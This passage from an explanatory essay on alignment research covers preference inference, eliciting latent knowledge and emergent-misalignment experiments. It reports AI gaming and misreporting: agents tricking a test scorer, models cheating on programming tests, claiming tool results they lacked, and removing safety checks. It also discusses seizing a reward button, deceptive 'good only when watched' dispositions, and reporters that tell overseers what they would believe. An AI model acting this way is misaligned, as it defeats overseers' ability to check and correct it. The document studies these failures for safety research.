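The proxy goal "what the rater will reward" is harder to remove because it differs from "what is good" only where the rater is mistaken, and in those cases the label is wrong too. If the proxy assigns probability 0.9 to a mistaken label and the intended goal assigns it 0.1, each mistake moves the odds 3.2 bits towards the proxy. More labels from the same rater make this worse. A better-informed rater can correct the labels, but the model can then learn to predict that rater instead. Heavy optimization against a reward model also selects for these mistakes.

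### When the examples leave the choice open

If no examples separate two goals, which one a model learns depends on its existing tendencies. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tests this by first tying a value to a surface feature and then separating them. For example, the model might read about a user who repeatedly chooses an AI assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally. It then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The model has generalized from the value if it predicts the informal assistant, and from the style if it predicts the formal one.

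The values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values from a standard psychological theory. The surface features were 20 preferences that crowdworkers had judged shallow. Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 combinations of these in settings such as healthcare and finance. They showed nine models 5, 20 or 40 examples before each test question. The table gives the share of answers that followed the value. A model that answered at random would score 50%.

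| Model, from highest to lowest score | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the value | Told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
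| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |

Overall, the models followed the value 30% of the time. Explicit instruction raised this only to 33%, and reasoning before answering lowered it to 25%, apparently because the models kept mentioning the surface features as they reasoned. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The number of examples made almost no difference, as the odds formula predicts for examples that fit both explanations equally well.

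If we treat the 70 to 30 split as a prior, it favors the surface feature by only 1.2 bits. By the count above, one example that separated the value from the feature would outweigh that. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test this, because the value and the feature always appeared together in their examples.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values the options embodied, the models matched options to values accurately, so they didn't lack the concepts. They were bad at inferring which concept explained someone's choices. They did somewhat better with values that they rated as distinctive, which fits the idea that a concept is harder to pick out when others are similar to it.

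The value-based choice may not always have been the right answer, though. Somebody who has chosen the formal assistant 40 times may just like formality. In the human checks on the benchmark, people predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them the user's values, so this isn't a fair comparison. The test also measured how well chatbots predict a user's choices from examples in a prompt, not what goal a model acquires in training. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025.

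### Preferences from behaviour alone

Training on human feedback assumes that an observer can work out people's values from their choices, an assumption that Ahmed and colleagues criticise. A theorem shows that choices alone are not enough, however many the observer sees. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), consider an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Call this complete pattern of behaviour the policy π. The observer wants to explain it with a reward function R, which scores each action according to what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour with all of the person's skill and bias. A pair fits if

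p(R) = π

Take a man who keeps buying lottery tickets. Most people would say that he wants to be rich and misjudges the odds. But at least three odd explanations also fit everything he does:

- He wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and outputs π.
- He is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what he does. The reward is 1 for whatever action π prescribes and 0 for any other.
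- He is perfectly irrational and hates everything he does. The reward is −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the lowest score.

A preference for simple explanations would normally get rid of such inventions. Here it doesn't, and the proof takes two steps. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, since a program only has to apply p to R:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a few bits

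And anyone who has the policy can build each odd pair from it with a few more instructions:

K(odd pair) ≤ K(π) + a few bits

Each odd pair is therefore at most a few bits more complex than any pair that fits, including the true one, so a simplicity prior can favour the true explanation by at most those few bits.

A fourth rival explanation is more troubling because it looks like a real psychology. It reverses the sign of the true reward, then has the planner reverse it back before acting. Under this explanation, the man wants to be poor and pursues poverty by acting as if he wanted to be rich. The explanation is only two minus signs longer than the true one, and an AI that accepted it would try to make him poor.

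Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the odd ones, because it has to record which of a person's habits are mistakes. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. We call that a bias, but we call paying more for better chocolate a preference, and the behaviour alone doesn't distinguish the two. A critic replied that the true pair might still be the simplest way to generate what people do. He added that the same reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, since a "law" that merely lists every event fits too. This is a fair objection to the unproved claim, but even if he is right, the reversed pair's complexity is within a few bits of the true pair's.

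The simplicity prior also fails when it counts running time as well as length, according to an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, but the proof is only a sketch and needs an extra assumption for some of the odd planner-reward pairs.

The observer needs normative assumptions, Mindermann and Armstrong's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption, that people usually do somewhat better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the reversed pair. Another, that the digits of a social security number shouldn't affect a price, means that their influence belongs to the planner instead of the reward. Observing behaviour can't establish either assumption, because the rival pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. People often agree when they judge what others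 want, so they must already share many such assumptions.

Examining how a person makes decisions can help identify their goal, but it also requires assumptions. In the appendix's example, Alice calls in a hand of poker that she will win unless Bob holds one unlikely pair of cards. She may want his money and expect to win. Or she may be in love with him, take his confidence to mean that he has those cards, and want to flatter him by losing. Her program could distinguish these motives, because one version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. But the program is evidence of her goal only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. Researchers who search a network for its goal have the same difficulty.

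### Whether talk about values helps

A language model's training data includes people's descriptions of their wants and regrets, as well as the literature on bias, and this could supply the missing assumptions. But writing is behaviour too, and an observer can explain it in the same odd ways. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) compares the problem to hearing a dishonest politician. You can predict every word of the speech without taking any of it as information about what he believes. A model could similarly predict everything in a psychology journal and treat it only as what psychologists tend to write.

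In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples would be enough for an algorithm to learn the rest. Somebody labels anchoring as a bias and says that people are at least weakly rational. The algorithm forms a rough concept of a preference, then refines it by using the journals as evidence. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. The algorithm then forms a category that matches ours on the labelled cases but differs on others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that, with current methods, a component inferred from people's choices can predict those choices well without being a value that anybody holds.

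Language models have made the optimistic scenario more plausible, since they use the words "bias" and "preference" much as people do. But the theorem still applies. Both of its steps work equally well on a machine that has a pretrained model M loaded, because the instructions for building the odd pairs are still short there. M may shorten the description of the true explanation, but that description can't be more than a few bits shorter than those of competing explanations. M can, however, make the normative assumptions short to specify. If M already represents the ordinary distinction between wanting something and blundering, a designer needs only a few labels to select that distinction. The labels have to concern what is good for people, because more records of what people do would never distinguish the competing explanations.

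Comparing several kinds of evidence may reduce the number of labels needed. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested looking at where people's actions differ from what they approve of, since some biases affect one more than the other. People are more impatient, for example, in what they do than in what they recommend. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents. Researchers use prompts to give the agents chosen preferences, so they know which preferences they tried to instil, which they wouldn't know with people. A statistical model then infers preferences and decision errors together from how the agents play games.

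### What is true and what a person would believe

Even a correct concept of goodness can mislead if it is applied to a false picture of events. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan. People judge the forecasts, and the AI carries out the plan that looks best to them. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the theft, but the people watching the forecast see what looks like a safe diamond.

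One remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those scenes: a direct translator, which reports in human terms what the predictor represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree about the convincing fake, which is the case that matters. If the people labeling the training scenes make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better.

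With a small predictor, the translator may well be simpler than the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which is a lot of information, while the translator only has to locate a few concepts. But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's depends only on the human it simulates. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, the translator needs rules for recognizing a diamond among them, and a stranger representation would need longer rules. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on the translator's complexity.

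A pretrained language model could give the human simulator a further advantage, because pretraining has already taught the model to predict what people would say. The simulator may then need only a short description relative to the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the translator takes a thousandth of the information in a 14-gigabyte predictor, or 112 million bits. If each case that separates the two reporters provides 2.5 bits, a designer would need about 44 million cases in which a person would be fooled but the label is still right.

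Such cases are hard to find even with great effort. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person tamper with the vault and label the result, so that the label reflects what the tamperer knows and an observer doesn't. If there are a hundred software flaws to exploit, the observer may check three and miss the one the tamperer used. These labels can rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer patient enough to check all hundred. That reporter will still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

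Penalties on the reporter's form have run into similar problems. Christiano and colleagues thought penalizing computation was more promising, because a translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, but they couldn't show that this would be enough. The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later reviewed proposed solutions in *ELK prize results*. It discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

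A reporter can become a human simulator without any intent to deceive. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that the human simulator does its own reasoning, which may be much simpler than extracting the predictor's answer. Christiano and colleagues were looking for any possible failure, not estimating how likely each one was. If a model's concept of a diamond is close to ours, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, the translator could be short. The gap is likely to be widest where an AI understands something that people don't.

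### The reward button

Yudkowsky gave a physical version of the problem when Barnett proposed connecting an AI to a function that rates outcomes. He replied that the function has to exist somewhere in the world. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. During ordinary training, "the outcome is good", "the person thinks it is good" and "somebody presses the button" are all true or all false together. Once the AI can reach the button or the person, one can be true without the others.

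In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved during a hacking test, seemingly to learn how the test's scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' efforts to trick the scorer.

An AI might interfere with people even if it is nearly certain about what they want. Another appendix to the 2018 paper by Mindermann and Armstrong gives the reasoning. Suppose an AI can serve a woman's present wants, which is worth 10, or alter her so that she wants something very easy to supply. It is 99% sure that only her present wants count, and by that standard altering her is worth 5. But it gives a 1% chance to the view that whatever she wants afterwards counts too, and by that standard altering her is worth 1,000. The expected value of altering her is

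0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95

which is more than 10, so the AI alters her. A small remaining probability on the proxy is enough if the proxy offers a large enough payoff. Eight well-chosen examples that put the intended goal ahead by a thousand to one might therefore not be sufficient for a system with this much power.

While a system is still too weak to seize the button, designers can collect examples against doing so by building a simulated button and penalizing any system that seizes it. The system could learn from these examples that it shouldn't interfere with how people judge it, or only that interfering leads to a penalty in simulations. The examples fit both lessons equally well.

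## Experiments on how cheaply good and bad dispositions are learned

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programs with hidden security flaws. The examples fit at least two lessons: to write insecure code, and to act like someone who means harm. They found that models often learn the second along with the first. This is called emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. It is the nearest thing so far to a test of Hubinger's point that a better model can make bad goals easier to specify as well as good ones.

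### From bad code to bad character

Betley's training set contains 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with a program that has a security flaw, such as file permissions that are too loose. No comment mentions the flaw. After training, the researchers asked the model eight questions unrelated to code. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored under 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

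Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers at rates of about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for an open 32-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba, according to *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). These answers ranged from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. Drake and Eberstadt got almost no misaligned answers when they trained on the control, a matching set of 6,000 programs without flaws.

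Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect outside programming (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers from one field at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the matching sets of good answers did. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

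Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment again spread beyond the training task, even though the model had no bad answers to copy and rewards carry far less information than written examples. They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. If so, K(B | M) is small for at least one bad disposition B.

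Work with small adapters also supports this. Edward Turner and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and with adapters as small as rank 1 on a single weight matrix, which take up only kilobytes. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's group got models of 14 billion parameters to give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. These models had already been through post-training, so the size of the adapters gives an upper bound on the complexity of the misaligned disposition relative to a post-trained model, not a pretrained one.

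It is less obvious why the model learns the broad lesson when the narrow one would be enough. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution reaches a lower loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and is more stable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights reduces the error a lot, and stable if it still works after slight disturbances to the weights.

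Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid the broad solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over a run. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several such schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better on other subjects. They found no clear case, but they changed only the schedule, so a good narrow solution may exist that this search couldn't reach.

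Description length may partly explain the difference. A simple way to describe the narrow disposition is to add a condition to the broad one, as in "mean harm, but only when writing code", which makes the description longer. The model may have a shorter description that also produces insecure code, such as a concept of a careless programmer. If it doesn't, training that favours short descriptions will favour the broad disposition, and people who want only the narrow one will have to supply the condition themselves.

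### How much room the fine-tune has

Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method can affect whether a model learns the broad lesson. They trained the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, on Betley's insecure programs. In one arm they trained rank-32 adapters on all the model's weight matrices, and in the other they trained every weight directly.

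With adapters, the instruction-tuned model gave broadly misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the pretrained model did so 1.8% of the time. With full fine-tuning, the figures were 0.3% and 0.1%, about the same as after training on secure code. The contrast persisted in four repetitions with different random seeds.

They then varied the rank of the adapters:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose | Insecure code |
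|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The table has a prose column because a model trained on programs tends to answer everything with code, which could hide its misalignment. The decline also appears in that column, so the adapters with the least capacity produced the most broad misalignment.

Their explanation is that a malicious persona is already among the characters the model can imitate before post-training. An adapter that can change the model in only a few directions can't easily learn a separate skill for writing insecure code. It learns to strengthen the malicious persona instead, because that makes insecure code somewhat more likely, and this also strengthens the persona's other traits. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the separate skill, so strengthening the persona isn't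 necessary.

Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, most of which correspond to a recognisable theme. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the network's activity made the ordinary model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the next most influential features involved sarcasm and satirical bad advice, so the persona behind the misalignment may be partly malicious and partly joking.

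Drake and Eberstadt used a simpler method. They took the difference between the network's average activity over misaligned answers and its average over aligned answers as the direction of the persona. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes such directions, often called persona vectors, as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Drake and Eberstadt measured how closely the change from each fine-tune matched this direction, on a scale where 1 is the same direction, 0 is unrelated and −1 is the opposite. Rank-1 adapters scored +0.17, rank-64 adapters +0.05 and full fine-tuning −0.10.

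The persona direction also affects behaviour. Adding the direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for a random direction of the same size. In a different model, trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction cut the rate from about 21% to about 10%.

A further test measured how much a slight push towards the persona reduced the untrained model's error on the insecure programs. The slope was −0.52, compared with roughly zero for a random direction, so moving towards the persona helps with the task. But the slope on secure programs was −0.37, so about 70% of the benefit had nothing to do with the flaws. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure programs was only −0.004, as one would expect if a separate skill by then accounted for the model's performance.

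I think the experiment is informative, but a rank-1 adapter has "little room" only in the sense that it lacks independent directions of change in each matrix, not that it is short of bits. Even at rank 1, an adapter on all the matrices of a model this size has millions of trainable numbers, which is plenty of space to encode the instruction "write insecure code". The result shows that training reuses existing structure when the form of the change is restricted, which is only loosely related to K(B | M).

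The rank-1 model also wrote insecure code only 1.4% of the time, which suggests that it had barely learned its task. If adopting the persona was an easily learned way to produce insecure code, it was not very effective.

Other results limit how far the finding generalises. Adapters of any rank produced little broad misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model. Full fine-tuning also does not reliably prevent broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version on bad medical advice instead of code, about 22% of its answers were broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code.

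Drake and Eberstadt respond by adding a second variable, the distance between the training task and general misalignment in the model's representations. Training on a distant task, such as insecure code, leads to general misalignment only when capacity is limited, while training on a nearby one, such as harmful medical advice, does so regardless. Code may be closer to misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen. This explanation could be right, but they can't measure the distance in GPT-4o, and their measure in Qwen distinguishes tasks only weakly, so for now the second variable mostly explains exceptions after the fact. They present the work as a case study of one family of models, and the rank results come from a single seed.

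### Whether one persona explains it

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to any explanation of the effect that relies on a persona. They used the model's internal activity before any bad training to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After the training, the model gave worse answers to the prompts closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and how bad the answers were averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data.

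If the training had switched the model to an evil character, the character should have been evil on every subject. Li and colleagues saw roughly this when they instructed a model to play an evil character, since distance then made no difference. They also rewrote the training data, turning advice into code or code into advice while keeping the content, which cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

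The misalignment direction also varied with the data set. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it *more* misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt report a milder result. After correcting for patterns that all of a model's activity shares, they found a similarity of 0.27 between the code and medical personas, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs they compared.

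So the model probably has several partly overlapping bad dispositions rather than a single one, and each data set seems to bring out the one closest to it. If so, the odds formula has to include more rivals, each with its own length, and a measurement of one may not apply to the others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across 8 models and 13 data sets. It found, compatibly with this, that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

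The overall rates also reflect effects that have little to do with harm. *Position* (2026), a paper on the quality of evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences. After training on unusual aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the usual criteria for misalignment, and after training on scatological tastes, 4.5% did. Both rates are higher than Drake and Eberstadt's headline 3.4%, although the models and the judge were different. Their secure-code control rules out that any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, but not that any strange data would have.

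### Making a model good again

Narrow data can also restore good behaviour, apparently with less training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. The same number of examples of good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure programs, so the health advice had reduced the broad misalignment more effectively than the tendency to write insecure code.

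*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared good and bad training more systematically. The team crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four kinds of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and wrote good and bad answers for all 12 combinations. Bad training in one combination spread easily to other subjects but much less to other tasks. For instance, a model taught to give bad medical tutoring would also be a bad finance tutor, but would do less harm as a critic. Good training spread more easily across tasks, and almost any of the 12 good sets brought a misaligned model close to zero misaligned answers, whatever task had misaligned it.

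This doesn't yet show that good dispositions take fewer examples to learn than bad ones. Fewer than 6,000 bad examples would have worked. More importantly, developers had already trained all these models to be good, so the corrective examples only had to restore a disposition that post-training had built with much more training, and that the bad fine-tune may have left mostly intact.

The speed of recovery is also in doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that at first seemed to recover almost at once, after a handful of good examples, but it traces most of this effect to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the lengths were matched and the meaning was kept, models could be made misaligned and aligned again over repeated cycles. Other experiments on recovery may have the same flaw.

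A fairer test of whether good dispositions spread would start from a model that isn't already well behaved, and there is a little evidence of this kind. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request, with no training to refuse. About 7% of its answers were misaligned before any further training, and Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on narrow sets of good data either lowered the rate or left it about the same. They also cite Nitish Joshi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated facts. That looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, with a truthful persona in place of a malicious one. But LIMA's thirteen examples of refusing taught its model to recognise malicious requests only some of the time.

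Inoculation, a method from Daniel Tan and colleagues, adds an explanation to the training examples to prevent the model from learning a bad disposition, rather than removing it afterward. Drake and Eberstadt added text saying that the user had asked for insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, then tested the model without that text. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0% in the instruction-tuned model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the pretrained one. The share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%. The share of that code with security flaws fell from about 28% to about 10%, so the model had also learned less of the narrow behavior of writing insecure code. Each condition was run only once.

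The odds formula suggests an explanation. Suppose the initial odds are a million to one against a malicious persona relative to a decent one, which is about 20 bits, and that a program with an unexplained flaw is twice as likely to come from the malicious persona. Each example then doubles the malicious persona's odds, which is one bit, so after 20 examples the two personas are about equally likely. If the user has asked for the flaw, both personas would write it, so the ratio of fits is 1 and the odds don't change. With a sentence or two of such context in the examples, the designer doesn't have to correct the model's character afterwards.

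The formula also predicts more misalignment than was observed. At one bit per example, 6,000 unexplained flaws should make the malicious persona almost certain, yet Qwen gave misaligned answers only a few per cent of the time. A likely reason is that a third candidate, a decent assistant who writes insecure code, fits the data equally well. If so, training strengthens mostly that candidate and, to a lesser extent, the malicious persona.

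In their other attempt at prevention, Drake and Eberstadt trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while pushing the network's activity away from the persona throughout training. Misaligned answers doubled, from about 24% to about 50%, in three separate runs. They think that training compensated for the push by strengthening the persona. If so, a developer who knew exactly where a bad persona was could still strengthen it by trying to suppress it. On insecure code, however, removing the persona's direction during training reduced misalignment.

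### Cheap because probable

The explanation so far has been that a persona is easy to learn because a restricted fine-tune can reuse it instead of learning something new. A persona may also be easy to learn because the pretraining text makes it probable. The two explanations are connected, because a more probable persona takes fewer bits to select. It takes about 10 bits if the model gives the persona a probability of one in a thousand, but only one bit if the probability is one half.

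If the adapter's limited capacity explains the result, changing the adapter should change the result even when the pretrained model stays the same. If the pretrained model's probabilities explain it, changing the pretraining text should change the result even when the fine-tuning stays the same. Both explanations could be partly true.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic give a general version of the second explanation. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A chatbot's user is then talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. On this view, post-training needs less evidence to select a character that was already likely after pretraining. They recommend including good examples of AI characters in the training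 data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and acted badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Then they told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as deciding whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

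| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Converting these percentages to bits of odds shows that, on the covered scenarios, the good stories moved the odds about 3.0 bits towards the good action, while roughly the same quantity of bad stories moved them only 0.3 bits the other way. One reason could be that the ordinary text already contained many portrayals of wicked machines, so the extra ones added little.

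Part of the effect lasted through identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the ordinary model still made bad choices 34% of the time, and the model with the good stories did so 9% of the time. The model with the bad stories did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target. This complicates the symmetry claim, because a clearer representation of a bad disposition may make it easier to select against as well as easier to select.

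The test is limited because the models are small and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. It also measures how likely a bad character is at the start, but not how readily narrow training produces a broadly bad character.

Askin and colleagues tested whether misaligned answers spread beyond the context in which they were trained, using an artificial language where nothing is good or bad in itself. A prompt in this language is a string of steps, and each task has two acceptable answers, such as the last step or the first. They called one answer aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained a small model on both, trained it to give the aligned answers everywhere, and then trained it to give the misaligned answer in one small part of the language. The misaligned answers spread to other parts, just as bad advice does in English. They spread more widely for tasks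 the model had learned well and, for a hard task, when the pretraining data had contained more of them.

Since the labels were arbitrary, the "good" answers would presumably have spread in the same way if Askin and colleagues had swapped them. This is the clearest evidence that the spreading itself favors neither good nor bad. Any difference between the two in a real model would have to come from what people have written or from what developers trained first.

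However, a pretrained model's tendencies only partly predict how it behaves after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared, question by question, how harmless a pretrained model's answers were with how harmless the same model's answers were after post-training and a bad fine-tune. The correlation averaged about 0.3, so one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. The fine-tuning data evidently matter a good deal as well.

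### The missing comparison

None of these bad personas has a deceptive goal in Hubinger's sense. A model that recommends robbing a bank isn't taking even the basic precaution of giving good answers while people are checking. A deceptive model would do so, and would easily pass Betley's eight questions.

The closest result to covert misbehaviour comes from Wang and colleagues' work on models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. These models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but they were more likely than honest controls to claim results from tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a target. In GPT-4o, the toxic-persona feature was also more active, despite the 0% score. This behaviour is deceptive, but there is no sign of a long-term plan behind it.

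Nobody seems to have measured a good goal and a deceptive one against each other, in bits, under matched conditions. Such an experiment could combine methods that already exist. Researchers would start from a pretrained model without post-training and give it a simulated job, such as keeping a company's accounts. The honest disposition is to serve the company throughout. The deceptive one is to serve the company whenever somebody is checking, so as to collect as much money as possible in the long run. Using the same prompts, response lengths and formats for both, the researchers would look for the shortest program that brings the model to a set score δ on each, and compute

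Δ = C(deceptive at δ | M) − C(honest at δ | M)

A positive Δ means that the honest disposition has the shorter description. The test cases would need to include opportunities for theft unlike any in training, and some in which a small theft now would spoil a larger one later. Otherwise the model might have learned only a habit of stealing when unobserved, which is simpler than a goal. A harmless control would also help, such as a model that writes its reports in French when nobody is checking. Its extra description length would come from the condition alone.

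A comparison of program lengths could reveal a difference of thousands of bits but not a difference of ten bits, which is a serious problem because the estimated gaps between goals are small. Carlsmith's rough limit was 50 bits, while the scripts alone in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs varied by more than 6,000 bits.

A second part could be more sensitive. The researchers would train many copies of the model only on cases where somebody is checking, so that the data fit both dispositions, and see what each copy does when left alone. If one copy in a thousand stole, the honest disposition would have an advantage of about 10 bits. If none did, the researchers could count how many examples of unobserved theft they had to add before half the copies stole. They could do the same with examples of unobserved honesty for a model that starts out dishonest. The result would be in examples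 instead of bits, but it would measure what training actually does.

Repeating this at several points in pretraining would test Hubinger's claim most directly. If a better model makes both goals easier to learn by the same amount, Δ should stay about the same as pretraining goes on. The newer argument holds only if Δ rises, or at least starts out comfortably positive. Researchers could use models like those of Tice and colleagues to test whether better stories about AI can raise Δ. Each of those models took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, but most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the stories only in the last tenth of the base training, so researchers wouldn't have to pretrain a new model for every version.
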